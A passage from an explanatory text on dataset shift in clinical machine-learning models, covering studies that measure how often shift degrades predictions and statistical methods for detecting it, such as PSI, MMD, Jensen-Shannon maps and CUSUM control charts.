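Giving the model the identifier as an input is riskier. One of the Cambridge analysers handled only emergency samples, so a model given its identifier could learn to treat that machine as a sign of severe illness, much as a pneumonia network can learn to rely on the type of X-ray machine.

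## How often does shift harm a model, and how is the cause found?

Many changes in the data leave a model's predictions as good as before. A new laboratory analyser, for instance, makes no difference to a model that doesn't use its results. Published failures are a poor guide to how common harm is, because researchers are more likely to write about a model that broke than one that kept working. To estimate how often shift does harm, researchers have to test many models in the same way, including ones that nobody suspects of failing.

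A model's score can fall without the model getting worse. *A machine learning framework for predicting healthcare insurance claim denials* describes a model that predicts which claims an insurer will refuse. The model's area under the precision-recall curve was 0.881 for the first month of testing and 0.777 for the full twelve months. But this measure depends on how common the outcome is, and the share of refused claims was 44.8% in the first month and 33.0% over the year. The AUROC, which does not depend on that share, fell by only 0.035. Even the AUROC can fall without the model getting worse if the new patients are harder to rank.

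Worse predictions do not always harm patients. Fosset, Pensier and colleagues (2026) point out in *Clinical predictive artificial intelligence evaluation* that clinicians may already override predictions that have become less useful. Conversely, patients can be worse off even when a model predicts as well as ever, because staff no longer act on its alerts.

### Two models, one set of patients

As described earlier, Ji and colleagues test last year's model and a newly trained one on this year's patients:

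advantage = AUROC of this year's model − AUROC of last year's model

They call a prediction task shifted if the advantage is greater than zero. If this year's patients are harder to rank, both scores fall, so a difficult year does not look like shift. The advantage also measures how much performance a hospital loses by keeping the old model.

One model can slightly outperform the other by chance, so the researchers use a permutation test. The test relies on the idea that if the two models were equally good, swapping their results for a patient would make no systematic difference.

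1. Both models rank this year's test patients by predicted risk, and the researchers calculate the advantage.
2. For each patient, a random draw decides whether the two models' ranks change places.
3. The researchers recalculate the advantage, and repeat the whole shuffle 2,000 times.
4. The p-value is (1 + m) ÷ 2,001, where m is the number of shuffles that gave a larger advantage than the real one.

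If 19 shuffles beat the real advantage, the p-value is 20 ÷ 2,001, or about 0.01. A patient can appear in the data once a month and appears 34 times on average, so each swap covers all of that patient's entries. Treating the entries as different people would make the evidence look stronger than it is.

Testing many tasks creates another problem. With 1,010 tests and the usual 5% threshold, about 50 tasks would appear to have shifted even if none had. Ji and colleagues therefore use the Benjamini-Hochberg procedure, which sorts the p-values from smallest to largest and finds the last one that satisfies:

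p-value in position k ≤ 0.05 × k ÷ number of tests

The procedure accepts that result and all those before it, which keeps the expected share of false findings at or below 5%. To reduce the number of tests, the researchers first drop tasks in which the newer model isn't clearly better on a separate set of patients. They also require it to be better by more than 0.01, so that a trivial difference doesn't count just because the dataset is large.

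### A scan of 242 outcomes

Ji and colleagues applied this test to insurance claims from more than 1.6 million people, mostly in Pennsylvania and New Jersey. The 242 outcomes were 100 new diagnoses, 100 abnormal laboratory results and 42 kinds of procedure, each within the next three months. Comparing neighbouring years from 2015 to 2020 gave 1,010 tasks, of which 98 (9.7%) had shifted. (The comparisons for diagnoses began later, because they required a longer patient history.)

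| Outcome | Shifted tasks, 2016–2019 | Shifted tasks, 2020 |
|---|---|---|
| New diagnoses | 2 of 200 | 33 of 100 |
| Abnormal laboratory results | 32 of 400 | 19 of 100 |
| Procedures | 2 of 168 | 10 of 42 |
| All | 36 of 768 (4.7%) | 62 of 242 (25.6%) |

The overall figure of 9.7% therefore averages a period of little shift with the pandemic. Before 2020, a model that was a year out of date was clearly worse in about one task in 20, and almost all of those tasks were laboratory results. Ten of the 32 were versions of the kidney-function result that laboratories had begun to calculate with a new formula. Two more concerned a blood-cell measurement that the researchers had missed when they standardised the reference ranges. Only 4 of the 368 diagnosis and procedure tasks shifted in those years.

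These figures probably understate the harm to models in long use. A model that loses 0.005 of its AUROC every year would never fail a test that compares neighbouring years, but would lose 0.05 in a decade. The scan also measures only how well a model ranks patients by risk, and the kidney injury and heart surgery models described earlier ranked patients as well as before while their predicted risks became far too high.

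### Why a model's own past is a poor comparison

Hospitals more commonly compare a model's current score with its earlier one. When Ji and colleagues did this on the same tasks, they flagged 72, but only 37 of those were among the 98 their own test had found. The comparison therefore raised 35 false alarms and missed 61 shifts.

One false alarm came from predicting a high prothrombin time, a laboratory result that can indicate slow clotting. The 2017 model did worse on 2018 patients than on 2017 patients, but a model trained on 2018 data did no better. The drop may have been random, or the outcome may have become harder to predict. Retraining would not have helped, though a hospital might still want to know that its predictions were less accurate. One shift was missed in the colonoscopy task described earlier because the old model's AUROC had risen in 2020.

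Comparing a model with its own past performance doesn't require training a new model, so it needs a smaller amount of recent data. Both methods can be used only after the outcomes are known, which took three months in this study.

### What the 93% figure means

The same scan found a shifted subgroup in 93.0% of tasks. Taken literally, this would mean that almost every model was out of date for some group of patients after a year.

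To find these groups, Ji and colleagues noted for each patient whether the newer model's prediction was closer to what happened. They fitted a decision tree to predict this from the patient's inputs and outcome, used the tree to select a group from other patients, and ran the permutation test on that group. They included the outcome because a shift can harm predictions mainly for patients with a particular outcome. For example, if cancer screening starts at 45 instead of 50, last year's model will miss newly detected cancers among people aged 45 to 50, so the affected group is people of that age who have cancer.

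However, a search that uses the outcome can succeed even when nothing has shifted. Suppose two equally good models differ only by chance, and all 200 patients have a true risk of 11%.

| | 100 patients of type A | 100 patients of type B |
|---|---|---|
| Last year's model predicts | 10% | 12% |
| This year's model predicts | 12% | 10% |
| Patients with the outcome | 11 | 11 |
| Patients without the outcome | 89 | 89 |

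This year's model is closer to the truth for the 11 type A patients who have the outcome and the 89 type B patients who don't. If the tree selects these 100 patients, this year's model has an AUROC of 1 among them and last year's has an AUROC of 0. Among all 200 patients, both have an AUROC of 0.5. Testing the tree on new patients does not solve the problem, because it will select the same combinations of patient type and outcome again.

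The result also depends on the search method. For the five most common diagnoses, the search found 14 shifted subgroups with decision trees and none with logistic regression or random forests. Ji and colleagues chose decision trees because that method yielded the most subgroups. They checked that the models' disagreements were more than noise for only one outcome, where models from different years disagreed more than two models from the same year did. A better check would be to run the entire search on pairs of models from the same year and count how often it finds a "shifted" subgroup. Without that count, I would not use the 93% as an estimate of how often shift harms some group of patients.

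*Who experiences large model decay and why?* (Singh, Xia and colleagues, 2025) proposes a stricter test. The test defines subgroups by their inputs alone, and the user sets the minimum subgroup size and performance loss in advance. But because it compares one model's errors in two datasets, a subgroup whose outcomes have simply become less predictable would also count.

### Different patients or different risks

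Singh and colleagues also separate the loss due to a different mix of patients (covariate shift) from the loss due to a different outcome for the same inputs (conditional shift). A made-up example shows the calculation:

| | Share of patients, before → after | Model's error rate, before → after |
|---|---|---|
| Younger patients | 80% → 60% | 5% → 5% |
| Older patients | 20% → 40% | 20% → 25% |
| All patients | 100% → 100% | 8% → 13% |

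If the mix alone had changed, the error rate would have been 0.6 × 5% + 0.4 × 20% = 11%. The mix therefore explains three of the five percentage points, and the higher error rate among older patients explains the other two. But this split depends on which change is counted first. With the old mix and the new error rates, the total would be 9%, so the error rates would explain one point and the mix four.

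The calculation breaks down if the new data include patients unlike any in the old data. If the original hospital treated nobody over 90, nobody knows how often the model would have been wrong for them there. *Diagnosing Model Performance Under Distribution Shift* (2023) deals with this by comparing error rates only in a shared population, made up of the kinds of patients found in both datasets. The loss then has three parts:

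- the change in error when the old mix of patients becomes the shared mix, at the old error rates
- the change from the old error rates to the new ones, within the shared mix
- the change in error when the shared mix becomes the new mix, at the new error rates

Only the middle part counts as conditional shift. A large value there is a reason to look for a new treatment or coding rule, while large values in the other two parts suggest that the patient mix has changed. Acquisition shift can appear in any of the three, as in the lactate analyser example, so the calculation narrows the search but doesn't identify the cause.

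Singh and colleagues' method then searches for a few inputs that could explain the loss. It keeps every candidate that the data cannot rule out, so a small dataset may leave a long list. An expert then has to check which are real causes.

### A live feed at Michigan

A model can also do worse in use because the hospital extracts live data differently from the training data. Ötles, Oh and colleagues (2021), in *Mind the Performance Gap*, measured this infrastructure shift at the University of Michigan. Their model predicts which inpatients will catch *Clostridioides difficile*, a bacterium that causes severe diarrhoea. They trained it on hospital stays from 2013–2017 in a research database, which typically receives data between a day and a week after staff enter them. Daily predictions need newer data, so the team built a live feed with a delay of less than eight hours. From July 2020 to June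 2021 the model scored patients every day, but clinical staff did not see the scores.

Both the patients and the data feed differed from the previous year's, so comparing the live test with that year's results would not separate the effects of the two changes. The team therefore extracted the 2020–21 stays again, this time from the research database.

| | 2019–20, research database | 2020–21, research database | 2020–21, live feed |
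|---|---|---|---|
| AUROC (higher is better) | 0.778 | 0.783 | 0.767 |
| Brier score (lower is better) | 0.163 | 0.186 | 0.189 |

The extra extraction makes it possible to split the fall in AUROC:

effect of time = 0.778 − 0.783 = −0.005

effect of infrastructure = 0.783 − 0.767 = 0.016

total fall = 0.778 − 0.767 = −0.005 + 0.016 = 0.011

The 0.783 cancels out when the two effects are added. The model ranked the later patients slightly better than the earlier ones, but the live feed lowered performance by more than this gain. The 95% confidence interval for the total fall, −0.033 to 0.056, includes zero, and the effect of infrastructure was not statistically significant either. There were only 188 infections among 26,864 stays. The interval for infrastructure may be wider than necessary, because the researchers resampled the two versions of the data independently although both contain the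 same patients.

Ötles and colleagues assess calibration with the Brier score, the average squared difference between the predicted risk and the outcome (1 or 0). Time accounts for 0.023 of the increase in the score and infrastructure for 0.003. So the live feed explains the fall in AUROC, while time explains most of the loss in calibration.

The Brier scores are very high for such a rare infection. A model that gave every patient a risk of 0.7% would have a Brier score of about 0.007. The researchers used each patient's highest daily risk score, and these risk scores were evidently far above the true risk in both years. Since almost nobody became infected, the Brier score increased mainly because the risk scores rose further. At a threshold chosen beforehand, the share of alerts that were correct fell from 3.6% to 2.6%.

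### Swapping inputs to find the fault

Of the model's 8,070 inputs, 77% differed at least once between the live feed and the research database. Most of these differences were rare, and many were in inputs that had little weight in the model. To find the ones that mattered, Ötles and colleagues replaced one group of inputs in the live data with the research database's version and recalculated the AUROC. They did this for the first half of the live period, when the AUROC without any replacement was 0.769.

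| Inputs replaced | AUROC | Change |
|---|---|---|
| Medications from earlier stays | 0.787 | +0.018 |
| Medications during the current stay | 0.774 | +0.005 |
| Locations in the hospital | 0.772 | +0.003 |
| Laboratory results | 0.768 | −0.001 |
| Earlier diagnoses | 0.767 | −0.002 |
| Vital signs | 0.766 | −0.003 |

Even the data on past medications depended on the feed, because the research database lagged behind and the team had to fill in the most recent days from live tables. The team also had to identify which earlier visits had been inpatient stays, and the codes for this can change after the visit.

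The team found from the comparison that the two pipelines processed the same location codes differently, which it could fix by using the same program for both. Medication orders were harder to fix because doctors often cancel or change them, so the team replaced the orders with records of the drugs nurses had given, which come later but change less.

Swapping has limits. The changes in AUROC from individual swaps need not add up to the total change, because the inputs overlap, and small changes may be noise. The research database may also contain corrections that staff made after the prediction was due. If so, a live model could never have achieved some of the AUROC gained by a swap, and the earlier test on the research database gave too high an AUROC.

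### Testing models as they age

Tests on past data can also be too optimistic because researchers often mix all years together. In *Model Evaluation in Medical Datasets Over Time*, Zhou, Chen and Lipton (2022) instead trained models as a hospital could have, using only the data available at the time. They trained a model for each year, or each month in the COVID-19 data, and tested it on every later period. Their five sources were a US cancer registry, two collections of COVID-19 cases, an intensive-care database and a register of liver transplant candidates.

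The AUROC from mixed years was mostly higher than that of any model that could have been built at the time. Mixing years also favoured the wrong type of model in some cases. In the colon cancer data, neural networks and boosted decision trees did better than logistic regression for up to about four years after training, and worse after that. In the national COVID-19 data, this ranking reversed at about seven months. This fits the English heart disease study, in which AUROC fell more over time for the more complex models.

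The tests also showed when the data had changed. For lung cancer, the models' AUROC jumped in 1988, when the registry introduced new fields for how far a tumour had spread. When the registry dropped these fields in 2003, many models suddenly got worse. Models trained on the full history since 1975 avoided the drop seen in those trained only on the latest four years. Zhou and colleagues suggest this was because the full history included patients from before 1988, so the models had learned to predict without the fields.

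The main drawback is computing time, since the method may require a new model for every period. The longer version of the study, *Evaluating Model Performance in Medical Datasets Over Time* (2023), suggests using a sample of the patients when a rougher estimate is enough.

### How fast deployed models get worse

Few researchers follow a model for long enough to measure its decline. *Validation is not enough* criticises the common practice of treating a single test before deployment as evidence that a model will remain reliable. *From Logistic Regression to Foundation Models*, a 2025 review, found that few studies followed a model for more than 12 months. In those that did, calibration often deteriorated within one to three years, although one study reported that the calibration slope stayed stable for about three years.

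The models described earlier declined at very different rates. The veterans' risk score held steady for two years before it drifted, though Kolla and colleagues used only December scores, so they could not see changes within a year. The Hong Kong intensive-care study found little loss of performance over a decade. *Episode- and Hospital-Level Modeling of Pan-Resistant Healthcare-Associated Infections (2020–2024)* reports that the model of resistant infections did far worse after a year, but the later test was so small that the interval for its AUROC runs from 0.47 to 0.70.

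In *Simulation of covariate and concept drift in machine learning hospital admission prediction*, Williams, Sinha and colleagues (2026) trained a model on 2016 and 2017 visits to an emergency department in Perth, Australia, to predict which patients would need admission. They then simulated its use on 455,496 visits from 2018 to 2023, with and without retraining.

| | Original model, 2016–17 | Original model, 2018–23 | Retrained every six months, 2018–23 |
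|---|---|---|---|
| AUROC | 0.860 | 0.875 | 0.893 |
| Average gap between predicted and observed risk | 1.2 points | 4.7 points | 2.6 points |
| Average error in daily admissions | 0.04 | 7.4 | 4.0 |

The retrained model ranked patients better than the original model, whose forecast of admissions was off by an average of 7.4 a day, when about 62 patients a day needed admission. A hospital that only compared the original model's AUROC with its past value would have concluded that the model had improved. The two models performed similarly in 2018 and differed most in 2022 and 2023. The worst quarter was the first of 2022, during Western Australia's first major wave of COVID-19.

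Shift may not explain the whole difference. Each retraining added the latest visits to all the earlier ones, so by the end the retrained model had learned from more than seven years of data and the original from only two. Some of the retrained model's advantage may come from having more patients. Ji and colleagues' test largely avoids this problem because each of its two models learns from a single year of data.

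## How can a shift be detected in a working system?

Most of the measurements described so far relied on outcomes, which the researchers already had when they looked back over years of records. A hospital using a model today can check its patients' inputs and scores for shifts right away, but it may have to wait months to learn which predictions were right.

### Comparing one input at a time

The population stability index (PSI), a standard tool in credit scoring, compares how often each range of values occurs in two periods. If p is a range's share of the old data and q its share of the new data, then:

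PSI = sum over all ranges of (q − p) × ln(q ÷ p)

The two factors always have the same sign, so any change raises the index, and two identical distributions give 0. Suppose a hospital's lactate results change like this:

| Lactate (mmol/L) | Old share | New share | Contribution to PSI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Below 1 | 30% | 20% | 0.041 |
| 1 to 2 | 45% | 45% | 0 |
| 2 to 4 | 20% | 27% | 0.021 |
| Above 4 | 5% | 8% | 0.014 |
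| All | 100% | 100% | 0.076 |

By the usual rule of thumb, a PSI below 0.10 means little change and one of 0.25 or more means a significant change. *Metric Hub* (2026), a catalogue of data-quality measures for medical AI, sets the upper threshold at 0.2 instead. Under either threshold, this hospital has no need to investigate.

Ba (2026), in *Asymptotic Divergence-Based Monitoring for Data Drift in Production AI Systems*, objects that these thresholds have no statistical basis, because the PSI that arises by chance depends on the number of results and the number of ranges. *A critical review of existing and new population stability testing procedures* (2023) cites earlier work with the same criticism. A better rule, which Yurdakul and Naranjo derived in 2021, uses the number of results in the old data (n) and the new data (m):

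test value = n × m ÷ (n + m) × PSI

If nothing has changed, this value approximately follows a chi-square distribution with one fewer degree of freedom than the number of ranges. With four ranges, chance alone gives a value above 7.8 only 5% of the time. With 200 lactate results in each period, the test value is 7.6, which could be chance. With 1,000 in each period, it is 38, which chance would very rarely produce. With only 50 results in each period, even a PSI of 0.25 could be chance.

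The PSI also cannot be calculated if a range is empty in one of the periods, because the logarithm is then undefined. A new diagnosis code always causes this problem. For such data, Ba recommends the Jensen-Shannon divergence, which is described below with the temporal maps.

The Kolmogorov-Smirnov test compares a numerical input between the two periods without dividing its values into ranges. It finds the value at which the share of patients below it differs most, then tests whether that gap is larger than chance would explain.

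### Thousands of inputs and thousands of patients

With enough patients, almost any difference is statistically significant. Suppose a diagnosis code becomes more common, rising from 10.0% to 10.5% of patients, with 50,000 patients in each period. The average frequency is 10.25%, so the standard error of the difference is:

√(0.1025 × 0.8975 × (1 ÷ 50,000 + 1 ÷ 50,000)) = 0.0019

The difference of 0.005 is 2.6 standard errors, which gives a p-value of about 0.009. With 5,000 patients in each period, the same difference would give a p-value of about 0.4. But if the code adds 0.5 to a patient's log-odds, the change raises the average log-odds by only 0.0025, too little for a doctor to notice.

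Testing every input separately produces many false alarms when a model has many inputs. The Michigan infection model had about 8,000. Testing each at the 5% level would give about 400 false alarms even if nothing had changed, and testing again next month would give about 400 more. Ba recommends the Benjamini-Hochberg procedure, which Ji and colleagues used for their scan of outcomes. It doesn't remove alarms about real differences that are too small to matter, so a hospital also needs to set a minimum size of change before raising an alarm.

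Testing each input separately can also miss a change in how inputs occur together. Heart failure codes and diuretic prescriptions might each be as common as before but no longer occur in the same patients.

### Comparing whole patients

Maximum mean discrepancy (MMD) compares all inputs together. It starts from a similarity between two patients, which is 1 if their inputs are identical and approaches 0 as they become more different. A common choice is:

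similarity = exp(−distance² ÷ 2σ²)

Here σ sets how quickly the similarity falls with distance. The discrepancy is then:

MMD² = average similarity of two old patients + average similarity of two new patients − 2 × average similarity of an old and a new patient

If the averages are 0.60, 0.58 and 0.55, MMD² is 0.60 + 0.58 − 2 × 0.55 = 0.08. A permutation test, like the one Ji and colleagues used, shows whether chance could explain this value. Each shuffle randomly assigns all the patients to an "old" or a "new" group.

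Another method is to train a classifier to tell old data from new:

1. Label every patient from the old period 0 and every patient from the new period 1.
2. Train a model on half of the patients to predict this label from the inputs.
3. Calculate its AUROC on the other half.

An AUROC close to 0.5 means the classifier found no difference between the periods. A higher one means the periods differ, and the inputs the classifier relies on show where to look. Ji and colleagues used such a classifier to begin looking for the inputs that changed in 2020. But a classifier can reach an AUROC of 1 from a single trivial difference. When the Boston hospital replaced its record software, the new item number for heart rate alone would have let a classifier separate the periods perfectly, even if the prediction model used the expert-defined concept "heart rate" and needed no correction.

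Paiva, Gonçalves and colleagues (2024), in *A New Natural Language Processing–Inspired Methodology*, applied five measures of drift, including a classifier, to a Brazilian COVID-19 registry and to the Boston intensive-care database. They found the Jensen-Shannon divergence especially effective, but warn that some of the other measures, such as the distance between the average patients of two periods, are sensitive to extreme values, so one mistyped weight could raise an alarm.

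### Testing the model's own scores

A hospital can also use any of the tests above to compare the scores that its model gives to old and new patients. This method, called black box shift detection, reduces thousands of inputs to one or a few numbers and largely ignores inputs that the model hardly uses.

Subasri, Krishnan and colleagues (2025), in *Detecting and Remediating Harmful Data Shifts for the Responsible Deployment*, tested shift detection on the records of 143,049 patients at seven Toronto hospitals. Their neural network predicted every 24 hours whether a patient would die within two weeks. After comparing several detection methods on artificial shifts, they chose maximum mean discrepancy (MMD) applied to the network's output.

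One study detected two changes, in 2015 and 2018, in how often a hospital ordered two blood tests, BNP (a marker of heart failure) and D-dimer (a marker of blood clots). Both changes worsened the model's predictions. In patients with respiratory disease, for example, the AUROC fell by 0.12. Comparing the pandemic as a whole with earlier years revealed no shift, but a 14-day window, moved forward one day at a time, revealed one in April 2020, during the first wave.

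The method did not detect a switch to high-sensitivity troponin tests at two of the hospitals, although a similar switch in Germany more than doubled the share of positive results. The recorded troponin values may still have changed, because a model's scores can change very little when an input with little weight changes a great deal.

Some shifts cannot be detected from a model's inputs or scores. If a new drug halves the death rate and patients arrive in the same condition as before, the model receives the same inputs and gives the same scores. Its predictions are now too high, which can be detected only by comparing them with outcomes.

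### Maps of change over time

The tests so far compare two periods, so someone has to choose which two. Information-geometric temporal projections compare every period with every other and draw the result as a map. The steps are:

1. Divide the records into batches, such as months or years.
2. Estimate the distribution of the inputs in each batch.
3. Calculate the distance between each pair of distributions.
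4. Place each batch as a point on a map with two or three dimensions, so that the distances on the map match the calculated ones as closely as possible. This step is called multidimensional scaling.

For step 3, the method uses the Jensen-Shannon divergence. If p and q are the shares of a value in the two batches and a is their average, then:

divergence = ½ × sum of p × log₂(p ÷ a) + ½ × sum of q × log₂(q ÷ a)

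The distance is the square root of the divergence. It is 0 for identical distributions and 1 for distributions with no values in common. If a code rises from 10% to 20% of patients, the distance is 0.12. The distance can still be calculated when a value is absent from one batch, because a is above zero whenever either share is.

On the map, a slow trend appears as a line of points and an abrupt change as a gap between two groups. Seasonal changes appear as loops, because each winter lies close to the previous one.

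Fernández-Narro, Ferri and colleagues (2025), in *Unsupervised Characterization of Temporal Dataset Shifts as an Early Indicator*, tested whether such maps also reflect how well models perform. They used 239,246 admissions from 2008 to 2019 in MIMIC-IV, the Boston database, to predict death in hospital from patient characteristics and broad groups of diagnosis and procedure codes. They trained a random forest and a gradient boosting model (both combine many decision trees) on each year's data and tested them on every year. They then drew two maps of the years, one from the distances between the years' data and one from the models' results.

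Both maps split into an early and a late group of years around the 2015 switch to ICD-10. The groups were 2008–2014 and 2015–2019 for the data, and 2008–2013 and 2014–2019 for the random forest's sensitivity. Models did best on years from the same side of the split as their training data. A Fisher exact test, which measures whether two groupings agree more than expected by chance, gave p-values of 0.02 to 0.03 for all six performance measures of the random forest. One of the twelve results, for gradient boosting, was not significant.

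These p-values are weaker evidence than they appear. The test treats the twelve years as independent, but neighbouring years resemble each other. Two unrelated trends over the same period could also each split into an early and a late half, and would then pass the test. The database disguises dates, so an admission's year can be off by one. The main map also used only 15% of the variation in the data, although a second way of compressing the data gave the same two groups. The study presents the map as an early indicator, but the map was drawn from all twelve years of data. It is still unclear whether a hospital could have used it in 2015 to foresee a loss of performance.

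The same group has since released *dashi*, a Python library for this kind of analysis (Fernández-Narro, Ferri and colleagues, 2026). One part draws the maps for periods or for hospitals. A second part trains a model on each batch and tests it on all the others, so users can check whether a gap on the map coincides with a loss of performance.

One of the library's demonstrations used dispatchers' notes from 2,574,230 emergency calls in the Valencia region of Spain between 2014 and 2025. A language model turned each note into a list of numbers. The map separated the earliest calls from all later ones, because the service had changed its protocols and storage system at the end of 2014. It also separated warm months from cold ones. Models trained only on calls from 2014 did worst on other years.

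Models performed better on the calls from 2020 than on those from any other year, whichever year's data they had learned from, even though the data had shifted. Fernández-Narro and colleagues attribute this to the lockdown, which reduced the variety of emergencies.

### Chest X-rays at the start of COVID-19

Performance can also stay the same while the data change. Kore, Abbasi Bavil and colleagues studied 239,235 chest X-rays taken between 2016 and 2020 at a hospital group in Mississauga, Canada, in *Empirical data drift detection experiments on real-world medical imaging data* (2024). Their model scored each image for 14 findings. To detect drift, they described each image with these 14 scores and 512 numbers from a separate network, and compared periods with MMD. Each comparison used 500 images from each of two 30-day periods, with a 30-day gap between the periods.

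When COVID-19 arrived, the AUROC averaged over the 14 findings hardly changed. The drift test raised an alarm after some delay. It raised another when the first wave ended because the reference images came from a recent period, not from before the pandemic. With a moving reference like this, an alarm stops once the new situation has lasted for a while, and a slow trend may never trigger one.

The stable AUROC doesn't prove that the model was safe. A program had extracted the answers used to score the model from radiologists' reports, so a change in how radiologists wrote during the pandemic could have affected those answers. An average over 14 findings can also hide a decline in one of them. When the researchers artificially changed the mix of patients in further experiments, average scores changed by less than 3%, but results for individual findings varied more.

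In the same experiments, the drift test was more sensitive to some age groups than to others. With 4,000 images in each group, it detected a change when 5% of the new images came from added patients aged 18 to 35. For patients over 65, the share had to reach 30%. The researchers could not explain the difference, and they warn that such a test may protect some groups of patients better than others.

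Detection also depended on the number of images. When the researchers added men to the new group, the test with 4,000 images raised an alarm only after they had added an extra 40%, and the test with 500 images never did. A large radiology department may take 4,000 chest X-rays within days, but a small one may need months.

### Control charts

Once the outcomes are known, a hospital can follow the model's errors from week to week on a control chart. Suppose 100 patients a week each have a predicted risk of 10%. If the model is right, about 10 will have the outcome each week, with a standard deviation of 3. The simplest chart raises an alarm if a week's count is more than three standard deviations from the average, which here means more than 19 patients or none. It detects a sudden jump but misses a run of weeks that are all slightly too high.

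A cumulative sum (CUSUM) chart adds up the evidence. To detect a doubling of the odds, each patient contributes:

contribution = y × ln 2 − ln(1 + p)

y is 1 if the patient had the outcome and 0 if not, and p is the predicted risk. At a predicted risk of 10%, a patient with the outcome adds 0.60 and a patient without it subtracts 0.10. At a predicted risk of 50%, a patient with the outcome adds only 0.29, because the outcome was less surprising. The running total never goes below zero, so a long good period cannot offset a later bad one.

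| Week | Patients with the outcome | Week's contribution | Running total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 9 | −3.29 | 0 |
| 2 | 12 | −1.21 | 0 |
| 3 | 16 | +1.56 | 1.56 |
| 4 | 15 | +0.87 | 2.43 |
| 5 | 17 | +2.25 | 4.68 |
| 6 | 16 | +1.56 | 6.24 |

With a limit of 5.5, the chart raises an alarm in week 6, although no single week came near 19. Analysts usually find the limit by simulating many stable periods. A model that was still accurate would cross this limit by chance in roughly 4% of years, whereas testing every week at the 5% level would give at least one false alarm in 93% of years. A second chart, designed to detect a halving of the odds, shows when predictions have become too high.

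This chart can miss a loss of calibration in which errors cancel out. Suppose 100 patients have a predicted risk of 5% and a true risk of 10%, and another 100 have a predicted risk of 20% and a true risk of 15%. The model predicts 25 outcomes and 25 occur. A test for calibration drift therefore also multiplies each error by the patient's predicted log-odds:

sum of (y − p) × ln(p ÷ (1 − p)) = 5 × (−2.94) + (−5) × (−1.39) = −7.8

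The sum would be close to zero if the errors were due only to chance. Feng, Gossmann and colleagues (2022), in *Monitoring machine learning (ML)-based risk prediction algorithms*, built a CUSUM chart from such sums. A new model's exact performance is unknown, so the chart keeps re-estimating it and judges each new patient against an estimate from earlier patients only. They tested it on a model that predicts nausea and vomiting after surgery. During the COVID-19 pandemic, the chart raised an alarm for a version of the model without updates, while a version that they retrained continually stayed well calibrated.

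### Late outcomes and small groups

A control chart can't detect a shift until the outcomes are known. If the table above concerned deaths within 90 days, the alarm from week 6 would come about 13 weeks later. Using only the outcomes known so far would make the death rate look far too high, because a death is known at once but survival only after the full 90 days.

Shifts in small groups of patients take even longer to detect. If the odds double for everyone, the running total rises by an average of 3.1 a week and crosses the limit of 5.5 in about two weeks. On a separate chart for a group that makes up 5% of patients, the total would rise by 0.15 a week and take about 36 weeks to cross the limit. If only this group were affected, the main chart would be little help, because the number of outcomes would rise only from 10.0 to 10.4 a week. Keeping a separate chart for each of 20 groups would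 help find the affected group sooner, but it would also produce many more false alarms.

### When an alert prevents the event

An accurate model can also appear to fail because staff act on its predictions. Suppose it gives 1,000 patients a 40% risk of septic shock, staff treat all of them early, and the treatment halves the risk. Then 200 patients go into shock instead of 400, and a control chart shows the model predicting twice as many cases as occur. If the hospital retrained the model on these patients, it would assign a lower risk to similar patients, and staff might stop treating them early.

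Schuler, Bhardwaj and Liu (2020) conclude in *Performance metrics for intervention-triggering prediction models do not reflect an expected reduction* that the usual performance measures, calculated from past data, reflect a model's benefit only under certain assumptions. Without data on the intervention's effects, an evaluation needs strong assumptions or can give only a best-case limit on that benefit.

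A simple remedy is to monitor only untreated patients. Most of them have a low predicted risk, which distorts the AUROC, so Feng and colleagues instead monitor calibration, which compares patients with the same prediction. They show that this works under either of two conditions. One is that, among patients with the same prediction (and the same other recorded characteristics, if the analyst includes them), the decision to treat is unrelated to their true risk. The other is that the difference between untreated patients and the rest stays constant over time.

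A made-up example shows what happens when both conditions fail. A model gives each of 1,000 patients a risk of 20%. Half look ill to their doctors and have a true risk of 30%, and half look well and have a true risk of 10%. Doctors treat only patients who look ill, and treat more of these patients as they come to trust the model.

| | First year | Second year |
|---|---|---|
| Share of ill-looking patients treated | 40% | 80% |
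| Untreated patients who look ill | 300 | 100 |
| Untreated patients who look well | 500 | 500 |
| Outcomes among all untreated patients | 90 + 50 = 140 | 30 + 50 = 80 |
| Observed risk among untreated patients | 17.5% | 13.3% |

The model appears to have drifted, even though the patients and the disease are the same in both years. If doctors had treated 40% in both years, the observed risk would have stayed at 17.5%. That is below the predicted 20%, but a chart designed to detect changes would correctly have raised no alarm.

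As doctors come to trust a model more, they also leave fewer high-risk patients untreated. In simulations, Feng and colleagues investigated how too much trust in a model can delay detection of a real decline in its performance. If doctors treated everyone above a certain score, the hospital could not learn from outcomes alone what happens to such patients without treatment.

### FAMOS: monitoring at two British hospital trusts

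The Federated AI Monitoring Service (FAMOS) tracks an AI product's findings and how often doctors agree with them, so it doesn't have to wait for outcomes. Each hospital analyses its own images and sends only summary figures to a central dashboard, so patient data stay on site. In *Federated artificial intelligence monitoring service (FAMOS)*, Luis, Scarsbrook and colleagues (2026) simulated its use with past chest X-rays from two British NHS trusts, 898 from one and 564 from the other. Two commercial AI products read the images.

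To check the images, the trial's team described each one with a list of numbers and looked for outliers. The system flagged 78 of the 898 images at the first site, and about 90% of the flagged images had real problems such as poor positioning. But the method set its threshold close to the value that 10% of images exceed, so it would flag nearly a tenth of images at any hospital. The 78 outliers are therefore useful for quality control but are not evidence of drift.

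To check the products, the team used CUSUM charts like the one above, but tracked each product's findings instead of patients' outcomes. The expected rate came from a model based on age and sex. The charts signalled a change for three of the first product's findings and one of the second's. Each chart had a 5% chance of a false alarm, and the team did not correct for the number of charts. With 20 findings and two charts for each, for example, two false alarms would have been normal. Even if a signal was real, either the product or the patients could have changed, since the expected rate accounts only for age and sex.

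In the third part, four readers at each site accepted or rejected the products' findings in ten sessions over three months. Their agreement with the products stayed the same at the first site and rose from about 70% to 83% at the second, according to the researchers' model. No single reader's chart crossed its limits. The readers at the second site may have come to rely on the product too much, or they may have learned when it was right. Without correct diagnoses, the researchers could not tell which.

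Luis and colleagues conclude that such monitoring is feasible, and the dashboard showed results within about 20 seconds. But they did not introduce a known change to test whether the system would detect it. They also have image and product results for only one site, because the platform deleted the second site's raw data after 30 days, before anyone extracted them. The same deletion would have hampered a real investigation into a slow decline.

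### What an input alarm can and cannot establish

*Detectable, Task-Relevant, or Harmful?* (Badea, Rotaru and colleagues, 2026) provides the most direct test of what an alarm means. It changed the numbers that two chest X-ray networks calculate from each image, in ways that could not affect their predictions. Each network turns an X-ray into 1,024 numbers, then calculates 18 scores as weighted sums of them. If a score were 2a + b, for example, raising a by 1 and lowering b by 2 would change both numbers but leave the score the same.

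An MMD test on a compressed version of the 1,024 numbers raised an alarm in all six of these experiments, while a test on the scores raised none. Both results were correct, because the data had changed but the predictions had not.

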